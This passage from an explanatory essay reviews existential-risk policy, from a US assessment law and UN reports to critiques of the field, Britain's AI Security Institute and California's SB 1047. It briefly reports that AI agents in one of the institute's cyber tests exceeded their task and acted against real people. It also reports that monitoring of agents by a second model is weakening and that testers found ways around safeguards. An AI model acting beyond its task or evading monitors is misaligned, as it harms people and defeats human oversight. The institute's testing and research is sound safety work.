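The chapter on AI is the most open to challenge. Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. For example, a faulty warning system could convince a leader that enemy missiles were coming. They report surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 2% to 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, but do not adopt these figures. They also found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humans within 30 years. This finding fits poorly with their view that the risk is deeply uncertain, because a lack of evidence for an event is not very reassuring if nobody can estimate its likelihood.

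The chapter also became outdated quickly. The team ran its literature searches in September 2023, and the Act does not require another assessment until 2033. A ten-year cycle suits volcanoes and asteroids, whose risks hardly change in that time, but AI has changed a great deal since those searches.

Willis and colleagues recommend different responses depending on the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread. Agencies could extend their ordinary disaster plans to cover small asteroids and the local effects of eruptions. For pandemics and large asteroids, they recommend agreements with other countries. For AI, extreme climate change and engineered pandemics, planners should test their strategies against many scenarios instead of waiting for reliable forecasts. Willis and colleagues also recommend a larger federal research programme. Unlike *Future Proof*, they give no costs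 for their recommendations, which makes it harder to check later what the government has funded.

This assessment brought academic work on existential risk to a government audience. Willis and colleagues discuss Bostrom and Ord at length, as well as their critics' objections, and tried to design a method that people who reject longtermism could accept. They also thank Jason Matheny of RAND for advice and cite his paper on the value of preventing human extinction.

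### A duty to assess and a decision to spend

The Act does not authorise any money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, expected the Senate bill to have no effect on direct spending. It did not estimate the discretionary costs, which Congress must approve separately in its spending bills. An official who wanted to stockpile food under the new strategy would therefore have to request the money in the usual way, in competition with hurricane relief and the department's other work.

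The 2005 asteroid law gave NASA a duty that went unfunded, but it also set a deadline, so everyone could see that NASA had missed it. FEMA has no deadline for finishing the strategy, so it could postpone the work for years without breaking the law.

The assessment duty was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026, so it had outlasted the administration that commissioned the first report. Neither the statute nor the RAND assessment shows whether FEMA has since written the strategy or held the exercise. The evidence therefore supports two levels of uptake beyond attention, which are assessment, carried out by the government, and commitment, written into law. The only resources it documents paid for the RAND study, and it does not show a change in practice.

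The law arguably still matters. Jehn and colleagues noted that few agencies are responsible for catastrophic risk as a category, and the Act makes one department responsible for assessing it. An official there who wants to study supervolcanoes can cite the statute to justify the work. The public can read the RAND assessment, which compares six hazards in a common format, and use it to judge the 2033 report. Sundaram and Mani thought the Act had helped establish the field's importance in the United States.

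The argument that the law was symbolic is based on Congress's removal of the presidential committee, the budget proposal and the deadline for the strategy. The only task left with a deadline was to write a report, which may only delay a decision. But the removals do not prove that Congress intended the law to be symbolic. The sponsors may have accepted a weaker text because it was the only one that would fit into the defence act before the session ended, and Portman was about to retire from the Senate. The planning assumptions are also unusually demanding for a symbolic law.

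The strategy itself would be better evidence than the sponsors' statements. A strategy that assigned agencies to feed the population through several failed harvests, and estimated the cost, would go well beyond ordinary disaster planning. But FEMA could also meet the wording of the Act by adapting its existing hurricane plans.

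## The United Nations and existential risk

Most of the hazards in the American law cross borders, and one country's emergency plans can do little about their causes, so the United Nations is the obvious place for governments to deal with them together. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of threats to human survival to see how much attention the UN was paying to them. Of 97 mentions, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for everything else, including AI, synthetic biology, supervolcanoes and existential risk as a general category.

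The count can miss relevant work, because UN bodies can deal with a hazard for years without describing it as a threat to humanity's survival. In 2013, for example, the UN's committee on outer space recommended closer cooperation on asteroids. This led to the warning network that later issued the notice about 2024 YR4, and to a second group in which space agencies plan how to deflect an asteroid. Boyd and Wilson took account of such work, and urged member states to treat the neglected risks as they already treated asteroids and nuclear war. The cooperation on asteroids produced agreed procedures, but the countries that own nuclear weapons have resisted UN action on nuclear war, even though it received most of the mentions.

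### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Pact for the Future

The UN's leadership adopted the language of existential risk in September 2021, when Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of international cooperation. Guterres wrote that global risks were growing and that some were "even existential", and traced this to the nuclear age, when humanity "acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". He wanted a better definition of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but thought governments should act without waiting to agree on one. Because nobody knows which disaster will come next, he also wanted preparations that would work for any type of crisis.

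To support the case for cooperation, Guterres cited simulations of COVID-19 by the United Nations Foundation, a charity, and the company Metabiota. The two organizations estimated that about 5 million people died in the first year of the pandemic. With better cooperation, including faster detection and fairer distribution of vaccines, the toll could have been 1.0 to 2.6 million. With the weaker institutions of 2000, it could have been 10 to 19 million. These estimates depend on assumptions about how governments would have behaved, which is harder to model than the spread of a virus.

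The report surprised people who already worked on existential risk. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021) told readers in the effective altruism movement that the report showed unexpectedly strong interest and used "longtermist language". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of the field, counts the report's reference to existential risks as an example of the growing influence of the field's scholars. The shared vocabulary is weak evidence of that influence, since opponents of nuclear weapons had warned of human extinction for decades. A draft of the report that showed where the phrase came from would be much stronger evidence.

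Guterres made two proposals specifically about major risks. One was a report on global risks every five years. The other was an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, international banks, companies and scientists in a global crisis. It would not be a permanent body. In the 2021 wording, the platform would be "triggered automatically" in any sufficiently large crisis, whatever its cause. Written terms would set the threshold for activating it, its funding and membership, and the conditions for closing it, and regular exercises would test it.

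In September 2024, member states agreed to much less in the Pact for the Future, which neither created such a platform nor contained an automatic trigger. They asked the Secretary-General to work with them on a better response to "complex global shocks" within the UN's existing powers. If a volcanic eruption ruined harvests on several continents, the first proposal would trigger a response once the crisis passed a threshold that governments had accepted in advance. Under the Pact, the Secretary-General could still invite governments to a meeting, as he could before, but they would have to argue about whether the crisis was serious enough while food ran short. The asteroid warning network avoids this delay because its members agreed on their threshold in advance.

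The Pact for the Future extended the language of existential risk to governments. Guterres had written *Our Common Agenda* himself, but governments negotiated the Pact, and in its opening paragraphs they refer to "rising catastrophic and existential risks". They also attached a Declaration on Future Generations, promising to take the interests of people not yet born into account. The commitment is weak because neither document is a treaty. A government can ignore the declaration without breaking any law, and people not yet born cannot object if it does.

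The UN published its first Global Risk Report in 2025, based on a survey in which more than 1,100 people in over 130 countries rated 28 risks. The report assesses risk at a global level, but a survey of opinion cannot replace research on how likely each danger is or how it would unfold.

### The briefing note and its advisers

Researchers contributed much more directly to a smaller document, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), which tried to identify which ordinary hazards could grow into global catastrophes. Its seven authors wrote it for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations. Four of them came from outside bodies that specialise in catastrophic and existential risk. Two worked at CSER in Cambridge and two at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance,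 a Swiss intermediary organisation.

The team began with a list of 302 hazards that UNDRR and the council had already defined, from floods to pesticides. They asked specialists in UNDRR's expert groups which of these could escalate to a catastrophic or existential scale, and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they calculated the share of respondents who said it could. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict thought so, which gave it a score of 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 in favour and 39 against. The team excluded hazards with fewer than five responses and picked the ten with the most agreement:

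- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- disruption of infrastructure
- hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were missing from the original list.

This method finds hazards that specialists agree about, which are not always the most dangerous ones. A hazard with five votes in favour and none against would rank above one with 99 in favour and one against. The scores also do not distinguish a small chance of extinction from a larger chance of a regional disaster. This may help explain why algal blooms made the list and asteroid impacts did not, although the original 302 hazards included near-Earth objects. Stauffer and colleagues say that the ten hazards are not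 listed in rank order and that the list is incomplete. They used it mainly to find features that escalating hazards share, such as rapid growth, effects on several systems at once and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. Based on these features, they argued that governments should give less weight to how often a hazard occurs and more to how far it could spread, and should look for "circuit-breaker" actions that would stop it early.

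Sundaram and Mani's May 2025 review was part of the same project. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned it as a basic introduction for the team preparing the briefing note, which Sundaram and Mani also co-wrote. UN bodies asked for the research, which is good evidence of interest, but the Simon Institute, an outside organisation with a view on the subject, paid for the note's literature review and survey.

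Such a small circle of advisers can make mistakes harder to catch. Sundaram and Mani criticise Toby Ord for putting the risk from volcanoes this century at 1 in 10,000, and contrast this with 1 in 6 from a paper that Mani co-wrote. But Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, while the 1 in 6 is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. That is about the size of Tambora in 1815, which caused famines but came nowhere near ending civilisation. Mani may be right that governments neglect volcanoes, but this comparison doesn't show that Ord underestimated the risk by a factor of more than 1,000. A reviewer from outside the field might have asked for a clearer explanation.

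The advisers also worked on the UN's main agreement on disasters, the Sendai Framework of 2015, which governments reviewed in 2022 and early 2023. The Simon Institute says that the people involved had traditionally concentrated on natural hazards, and that the review introduced the idea that they should also deal with AI and biotechnology. That would be a useful change because most countries already have disaster agencies with staff. However, the institute has an obvious interest in describing the review this way, and raising an idea in a review doesn't mean that anyone has acted on it.

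### Mandates, money and separate treaties

UN officials can propose almost anything, but member states decide what the organisation may do and provide nearly all its money. Guterres acknowledged this in *Our Common Agenda* by letting governments choose which global problems needed new arrangements. He also asked them to give the World Health Organization (WHO) money without conditions on its use. Donors often earmark money for particular projects, so an agency may have plenty to spend on one disease and little to prepare for an unknown one. Prevention is especially hard to fund. Guterres wrote that investment in preventing wars pays for itself many times over, but that "we continue to make the case in vain".

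Even a well-funded UN would have no single place to deal with catastrophic risk. In a 2020 study that Sundaram and Mani summarise, Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes mapped the international rules that apply to global catastrophic risks. They found that governments deal with each hazard, or family of hazards, through its own overlapping set of treaties and organisations. International law covers several of the hazards but usually lacks a clear way to enforce the rules. The conditions that turn a hazard into a catastrophe, such as dependence on a few food exporters, receive even less organised attention.

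Biological weapons show how weak the rules for a single hazard can be. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975, but it has no inspection system and a very small budget. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, against Ukraine and the United States, and the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation, largely because Russia had little evidence. Even a well-founded complaint could fail, because permanent members such as Russia and the United States can veto the Council's decisions. If an attack happened, more than a dozen organisations might have to respond, including the WHO, Interpol and the UN's food agency. They have worked on a common plan with Canadian funding, but it is informal and not binding.

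The institutions that deal with nuclear weapons and pandemics are stronger but have similar limits. The Security Council has enforced the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has never enforced its five permanent members' promise to disarm under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The WHO can declare an international health emergency, but the recommendations it then issues are not legally binding. Countries also choose whether to let outside experts evaluate their pandemic preparations.

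One argument for separate treaties is that inspecting a uranium plant requires different skills from tracing a virus. Governments that disagree about one hazard can also still cooperate on another. If a single treaty on existential risk had covered both asteroids and nuclear weapons, the dispute over disarmament might have delayed the asteroid warning network. But under the present arrangement, no one is responsible for the connections between hazards, such as how a nuclear war would affect food supplies in countries that took no part in it. The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war is an exception, but it is temporary.

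### Cuts and new bodies in 2025 and 2026

The UN's finances became much worse after governments adopted the Pact. Several members, including the United States, its largest contributor, had not paid what they owed. In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget for 2026 by about 15% and abolishing almost a fifth of the posts it paid for. The United States also left the WHO in January 2026. An organisation losing staff will probably protect its existing duties before work on rare catastrophes, which is mostly new and seldom compulsory.

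Governments still made some progress on particular hazards. In May 2025 they adopted a WHO agreement on pandemics after more than three years of negotiation, though they left the rules for sharing pathogen samples, and the vaccines developed from them, for later talks. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which governments had promised less than a year earlier in an agreement attached to the Pact. But they lost ground on nuclear arms control when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

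This fits the pattern Kemp and Rhodes described. Governments created or lost institutions for single hazards, while existential risk as a category was addressed mainly in statements and reports. Many of the statements came from Guterres personally. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor could drop the subject without needing anyone's approval.

### Security for humanity

Some researchers think more UN action on existential risk could itself be dangerous. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had argued that national security is the wrong model when weapons can destroy everyone and proposed a policy of "existential security" to protect humanity as a whole. Hobson works at CSER, so this criticism comes partly from inside the field.

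Hobson and Corry start from securitisation theory. Under this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when a leader presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and uses this to justify exceptional measures that people would normally reject. Sears applied the same reasoning to humanity. But humanity, unlike a nation, has no government that its members can identify. Somebody must decide what humanity is, what it needs and which sacrifices are acceptable, and powerful states are the most likely to do so. Empires have used violence in the name of civilisation before, often against people they did not count as fully human.

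The change from threats to risks makes this worse. An army at the border is a direct threat, and people can see when it has gone. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so it never clearly ends, and almost any activity might contribute to it. In his work on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", for example, Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if a future technology let small groups cause mass destruction, and concluded that preventing such destruction might require constant surveillance of everyone. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would run such measures as an extension of existing international hierarchies, while claiming to act for everybody.

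The UN has so far shown little sign of moving in this direction. Its members would not even accept an emergency meeting that started automatically. The danger seems greater if a few powerful countries act through the Security Council, whose decisions bind all members, or act on their own and cite humanity's survival as the reason. Hobson and Corry offer no alternative plan for preventing a catastrophe. Their argument is better suited to judging particular proposals, since a worldwide surveillance system gives some people power over others in a way that an asteroid survey does not.

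### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Cremer and Kemp object to the values built into the field's definitions. They mainly criticize what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism and a strong form of longtermism with the belief that the best future contains the greatest total happiness. Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree.

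Cremer and Kemp support this with evidence about who holds such views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judges actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area, and very rich donors pay for much of the work and often advise on it. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory may still be true, but they argue that when experts disagree about morality, a small group should not choose which risks everyone else must run.

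These values can also affect practical advice. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Ord, who considers AI the largest existential risk but recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of stopping or delaying its development. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave the British government similar advice. Cremer and Kemp think this advice follows from an assumption that nobody can stop a useful technology, or from a wish to have it. They reply that governments have sometimes restricted a technology. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the military use of weather modification, and the ban seems to have discouraged further research.

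Cremer and Kemp's most serious charge is that the field could make a catastrophe more likely. They call the harm that comes from trying to reduce a danger "response risk". Governments could use fear of extinction to justify almost any emergency power, and they often keep such powers after the emergency. The nuclear threat, for example, led the United States to give the President sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons, and to build a system of secrecy that weakened democratic control. Cremer and Kemp call this tendency the "Stomp Reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. That result is suggestive, but governments may use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers did not measure.

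Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers state their moral assumptions, study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction, and let a much wider range of people deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

Supporters of the field can answer part of this without defending longtermism. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument mainly counts the lives of people already alive, and the New Zealand survey found that most of the public wanted plans for catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction is worth avoiding. Ord responds to disagreement about the future by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide together what it wants to become. Cremer and Kemp reply that making humanity safe already involves choices between values, such as how much freedom to give up for protection, and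 that no one can postpone those choices.

The documents written for the UN meet some of the criticism. Stauffer and colleagues define existential risk as extinction or the irreversible collapse of society, so a lack of technological progress does not count. They also study how hazards combine with weaknesses in society, as Cremer and Kemp recommend. Their survey went to disaster specialists in many regions, most of whom probably had no connection with the field. But "collapse of society" still depends on a judgement about which kind of society people need. And although Stauffer and colleagues asked a wider group which hazards could escalate, they did not ask ordinary citizens which protections they would accept.

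Attempts to broaden the field have made less progress. CSER and the Simon Institute set up a network to connect researchers with policy makers, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has brought in Latin American views. However, Sundaram and Mani found no institution devoted explicitly to global catastrophic or existential risk in Asia or Africa, where more than three-quarters of the world's people live. Governments there can vote on UN texts, but most have no local specialists to advise them on the content.

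## Britain's AI Security Institute

Few governments employ people who study catastrophic risk, so most depend on outside advice. But in 2023 Britain began hiring AI researchers as officials, in a unit that is now the AI Security Institute. When ministers want to know what a new model can do, the institute's staff can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's description.

### How the government changed its position in 2023

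In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI that mentioned existential risk only briefly, as "high impact, low probability". The same month, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in an open letter to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the *Financial Times* that the race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within a week all three had joined hundreds of scientists and executives in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

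Sunak said he was looking at the matter "very carefully", and in June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policy makers then as "in a state of panic". OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the white paper, so that release alone does not explain the change. The letters and the meeting are more likely causes because they came between the government's two positions, though public alarm about AI was also growing that spring.

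The government already had a body that could do the work. In April it had promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, originally meant to build up Britain's own AI industry. Hogarth became chair in June and moved the taskforce towards safety, and in September it became the Frontier AI Taskforce. One of its first researchers was David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who studies how to prevent AI from causing extinction. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and several national security officials.

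Later recruits came from AI companies. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to lead research, and Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, became chief technology officer. The technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and more than 100 by 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the institute has been very good at attracting top technical staff even though it pays less than private companies.

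### The charge of capture

Some critics thought the government had let a small movement set its agenda. Laurie Clarke made this case in a 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*. Donors connected with effective altruism had funded three of the four organisations the Taskforce had just chosen as partners. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Krueger had a $1 million grant from the same foundation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which wrote *Future Proof*, was about to second its head of AI policy to the government for one day a week. It had also presented Sunak's advisers with a paper, written with staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft among others, that discussed licensing the most powerful models.

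Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Clarke that talk of extinction distracted the government from present harms such as bias. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, which cites Clarke's article, makes a similar argument. Luke Kemp, then affiliated with CSER, thought that people with such close ties to the bodies they were trying to regulate could not be trusted to be objective. Andrea Miotti, who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, worried more about the companies and said that effective altruists had become "very subservient" to them.

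The government denied that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy, and said it had consulted widely and was also working on the benefits of AI. Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees supported strict regulation that the industry opposed. Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and had probably not got any better at it, but he thought the world had "gotten worse".

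Clarke's evidence shows that these groups had unusual access to the government, and they plausibly helped put extinction on the agenda. But if they had captured the government, it would probably have adopted the policies they wanted, such as licensing advanced models, which Britain has never done. The later record fits Miotti's concern somewhat better, since companies can still decide whether the institute sees their models. But a government that wanted investment and good relations with Washington might have left that decision to companies without any lobbying.

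### Bletchley and the later summits

Sunak held the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The guests included António Guterres, the American vice-president Kamala Harris and Elon Musk (GZERO Media, *OK, Doomer*, 2023). Before the summit, Sunak had pressed other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, 2023). He largely succeeded, as the declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and was signed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China. Leading companies also agreed to let governments test new models, and Sunak turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

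The governments also asked Bengio to lead a scientific review, now called the International AI Safety Report. A panel of experts nominated by about 30 countries advises its authors, and the British institute provides the secretariat. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support.

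| Summit | Edition of the report | Result for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Governments commission it | Declaration on catastrophic harm; voluntary testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Interim report | Companies promise to write frontier safety frameworks |
| Paris, February 2025 | First full report | Declaration that Britain and the United States did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Second full report | Emphasis on wider access to AI and its use in development |

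Each edition appeared shortly before a summit, so ministers could start from the same evidence. But the summits spent less and less of their time on safety. France renamed its summit the AI Action Summit and focused on investment, and India chose the name AI Impact Summit. The report's findings did not lead to binding rules or a shared commitment at any of the summits.

The institute has been easier to copy than the summit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in 10 other countries, including France and Japan, and Britain helped set up many of them.

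### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, but that its work would not change. At the summit, JD Vance, the American vice-president, had told other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The institute needed access to American models, so the government had good reason to drop the word "safety" from its name.

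The published work supports Kyle's claim. In April 2024 the institute tested models' abilities in cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of their safeguards, and their capacity to act autonomously. After the name change, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* still described the institute's field as "safety and security research" and covered the same main subjects. By then the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also funds outside researchers, for example through the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for work on keeping AI systems under human control.

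The AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, is further evidence that the institute remains interested in loss of control. It deals with AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies commonly monitor an agent with a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and is meant to stop it before it causes harm. In the technical paper behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

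The institute seems to have kept working on catastrophic risk despite the more familiar framing, probably because the same researchers continued that work under the new name.

### What the findings have changed

The institute's clearest effect is on the safeguards of individual models. Its testers look for ways to get dangerous help from a model and report them to the company before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit this testing with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says the aim is to fix such flaws before many people use the model. The government has an interest in making the institute look useful, but OpenAI has confirmed part of the claim, reporting in September 2025 that it had strengthened the safeguards on its ChatGPT Agent after the institute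 found ways around them. These accounts include no example of a company delaying or cancelling a model's release because of the institute's findings.

The institute has also had to change how it runs its own tests. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

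The institute's advice also reaches the prime minister. Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser while still the institute's chief technology officer. On 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. In the letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), the director, Henry de Zoete, and the director of research, Nate Burnikell, said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They thought, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems.

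The next day Burnham read their conclusion aloud to a committee of MPs and said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

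The letter did not cause the G20 plan or the institute's extra money, because both were announced before it was sent, although the institute may have influenced both through earlier briefings. Burnham had promised at his party's conference, two months before the letter, to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. In October HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) had announced another £120 million for the institute, more than the Taskforce's entire first budget. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter, and hackers who seem to have used AI had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. The letter did supply much of what Burnham told the committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes him as saying it was "unbelievable"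 how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since he took office.

### If a company refuses

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. MPs were already worried about this in 2024, when Computer Weekly covered reports that the institute had been unable to test some of the models promised at Bletchley. In July 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had early access to recent models from companies including Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

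Access is also less useful if it comes too late. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with a model before its release. Depending on a company's goodwill may also make officials reluctant to criticise it in public, because it could refuse them access to its next model.

A law could remove this dependence, and the government once promised one. After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers agreed with a parliamentary committee that AI needed its own legislation. They said they would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and would give the institute a basis in law (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). No such law has followed. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence,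 meaning AI far more capable than people, but the government said this was the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Narayan said soon afterwards that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train such a model there. John Buyers, one of the lawyers Breese (2026) asked about this for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who copies material without a licence risks being sued by its owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also doesn't cover models trained in other countries, which make up most of those the institute tests.

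According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the government proposed a new clause in October for another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The clause would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. Even with such a law, the government might struggle to make an American company submit to an inspection, although it could threaten the company's business in Britain.

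MPs want the government to go further. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Companies do not have to give the institute access, report incidents or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, and the government has no power to stop a release. The committee also pointed out that nothing obliges a company to act if the institute's assessment of a model is worse than its own.

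The AI Security Institute might not be the right body to hold these powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute would lose its standing as a trusted, independent technical body if it became a regulator. Companies might tell its researchers less if it could punish them. The committee wants the government to decide which risks are acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. The AI Security Institute could still advise the government under that arrangement, as long as someone else had the power to demand a model and to block its release.

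## Expert advice in the AI laws of California and the European Union

In 2024 Britain's ministers promised a law on frontier AI, but they have not passed one. California and the European Union both have such laws, and officials in both places appointed experts to work out much of the detail. California's experts wrote a report for the governor, while the EU's drafted a code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law.

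### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Three campaign groups sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped write it and campaigned for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the research organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California Action.

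The bill would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harm. They would also have had to be able to turn off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

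Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". However, he thought a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do.

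The objection about settings applies better to some dangers than to others. It makes sense to regulate how a biased model is used, because it does more harm in a hiring office than in a video game, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous wherever that person can get access to it. The objection about size is an argument for a broader law, which the bill's business opponents did not want. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the decision a setback and promised to continue.

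### The governor's working group

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted experts to advise the state. Three people led the group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, was among the reviewers of their draft. More than 60 people and organisations commented on it, and academics, companies and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of the responses.

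In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. Their main contribution was to broaden what officials could accept as evidence. Newsom had asked for rules based on science and on "demonstrable risks", which could have ruled out any danger that had not yet materialised. Bommasani and colleagues replied that evidence also includes simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

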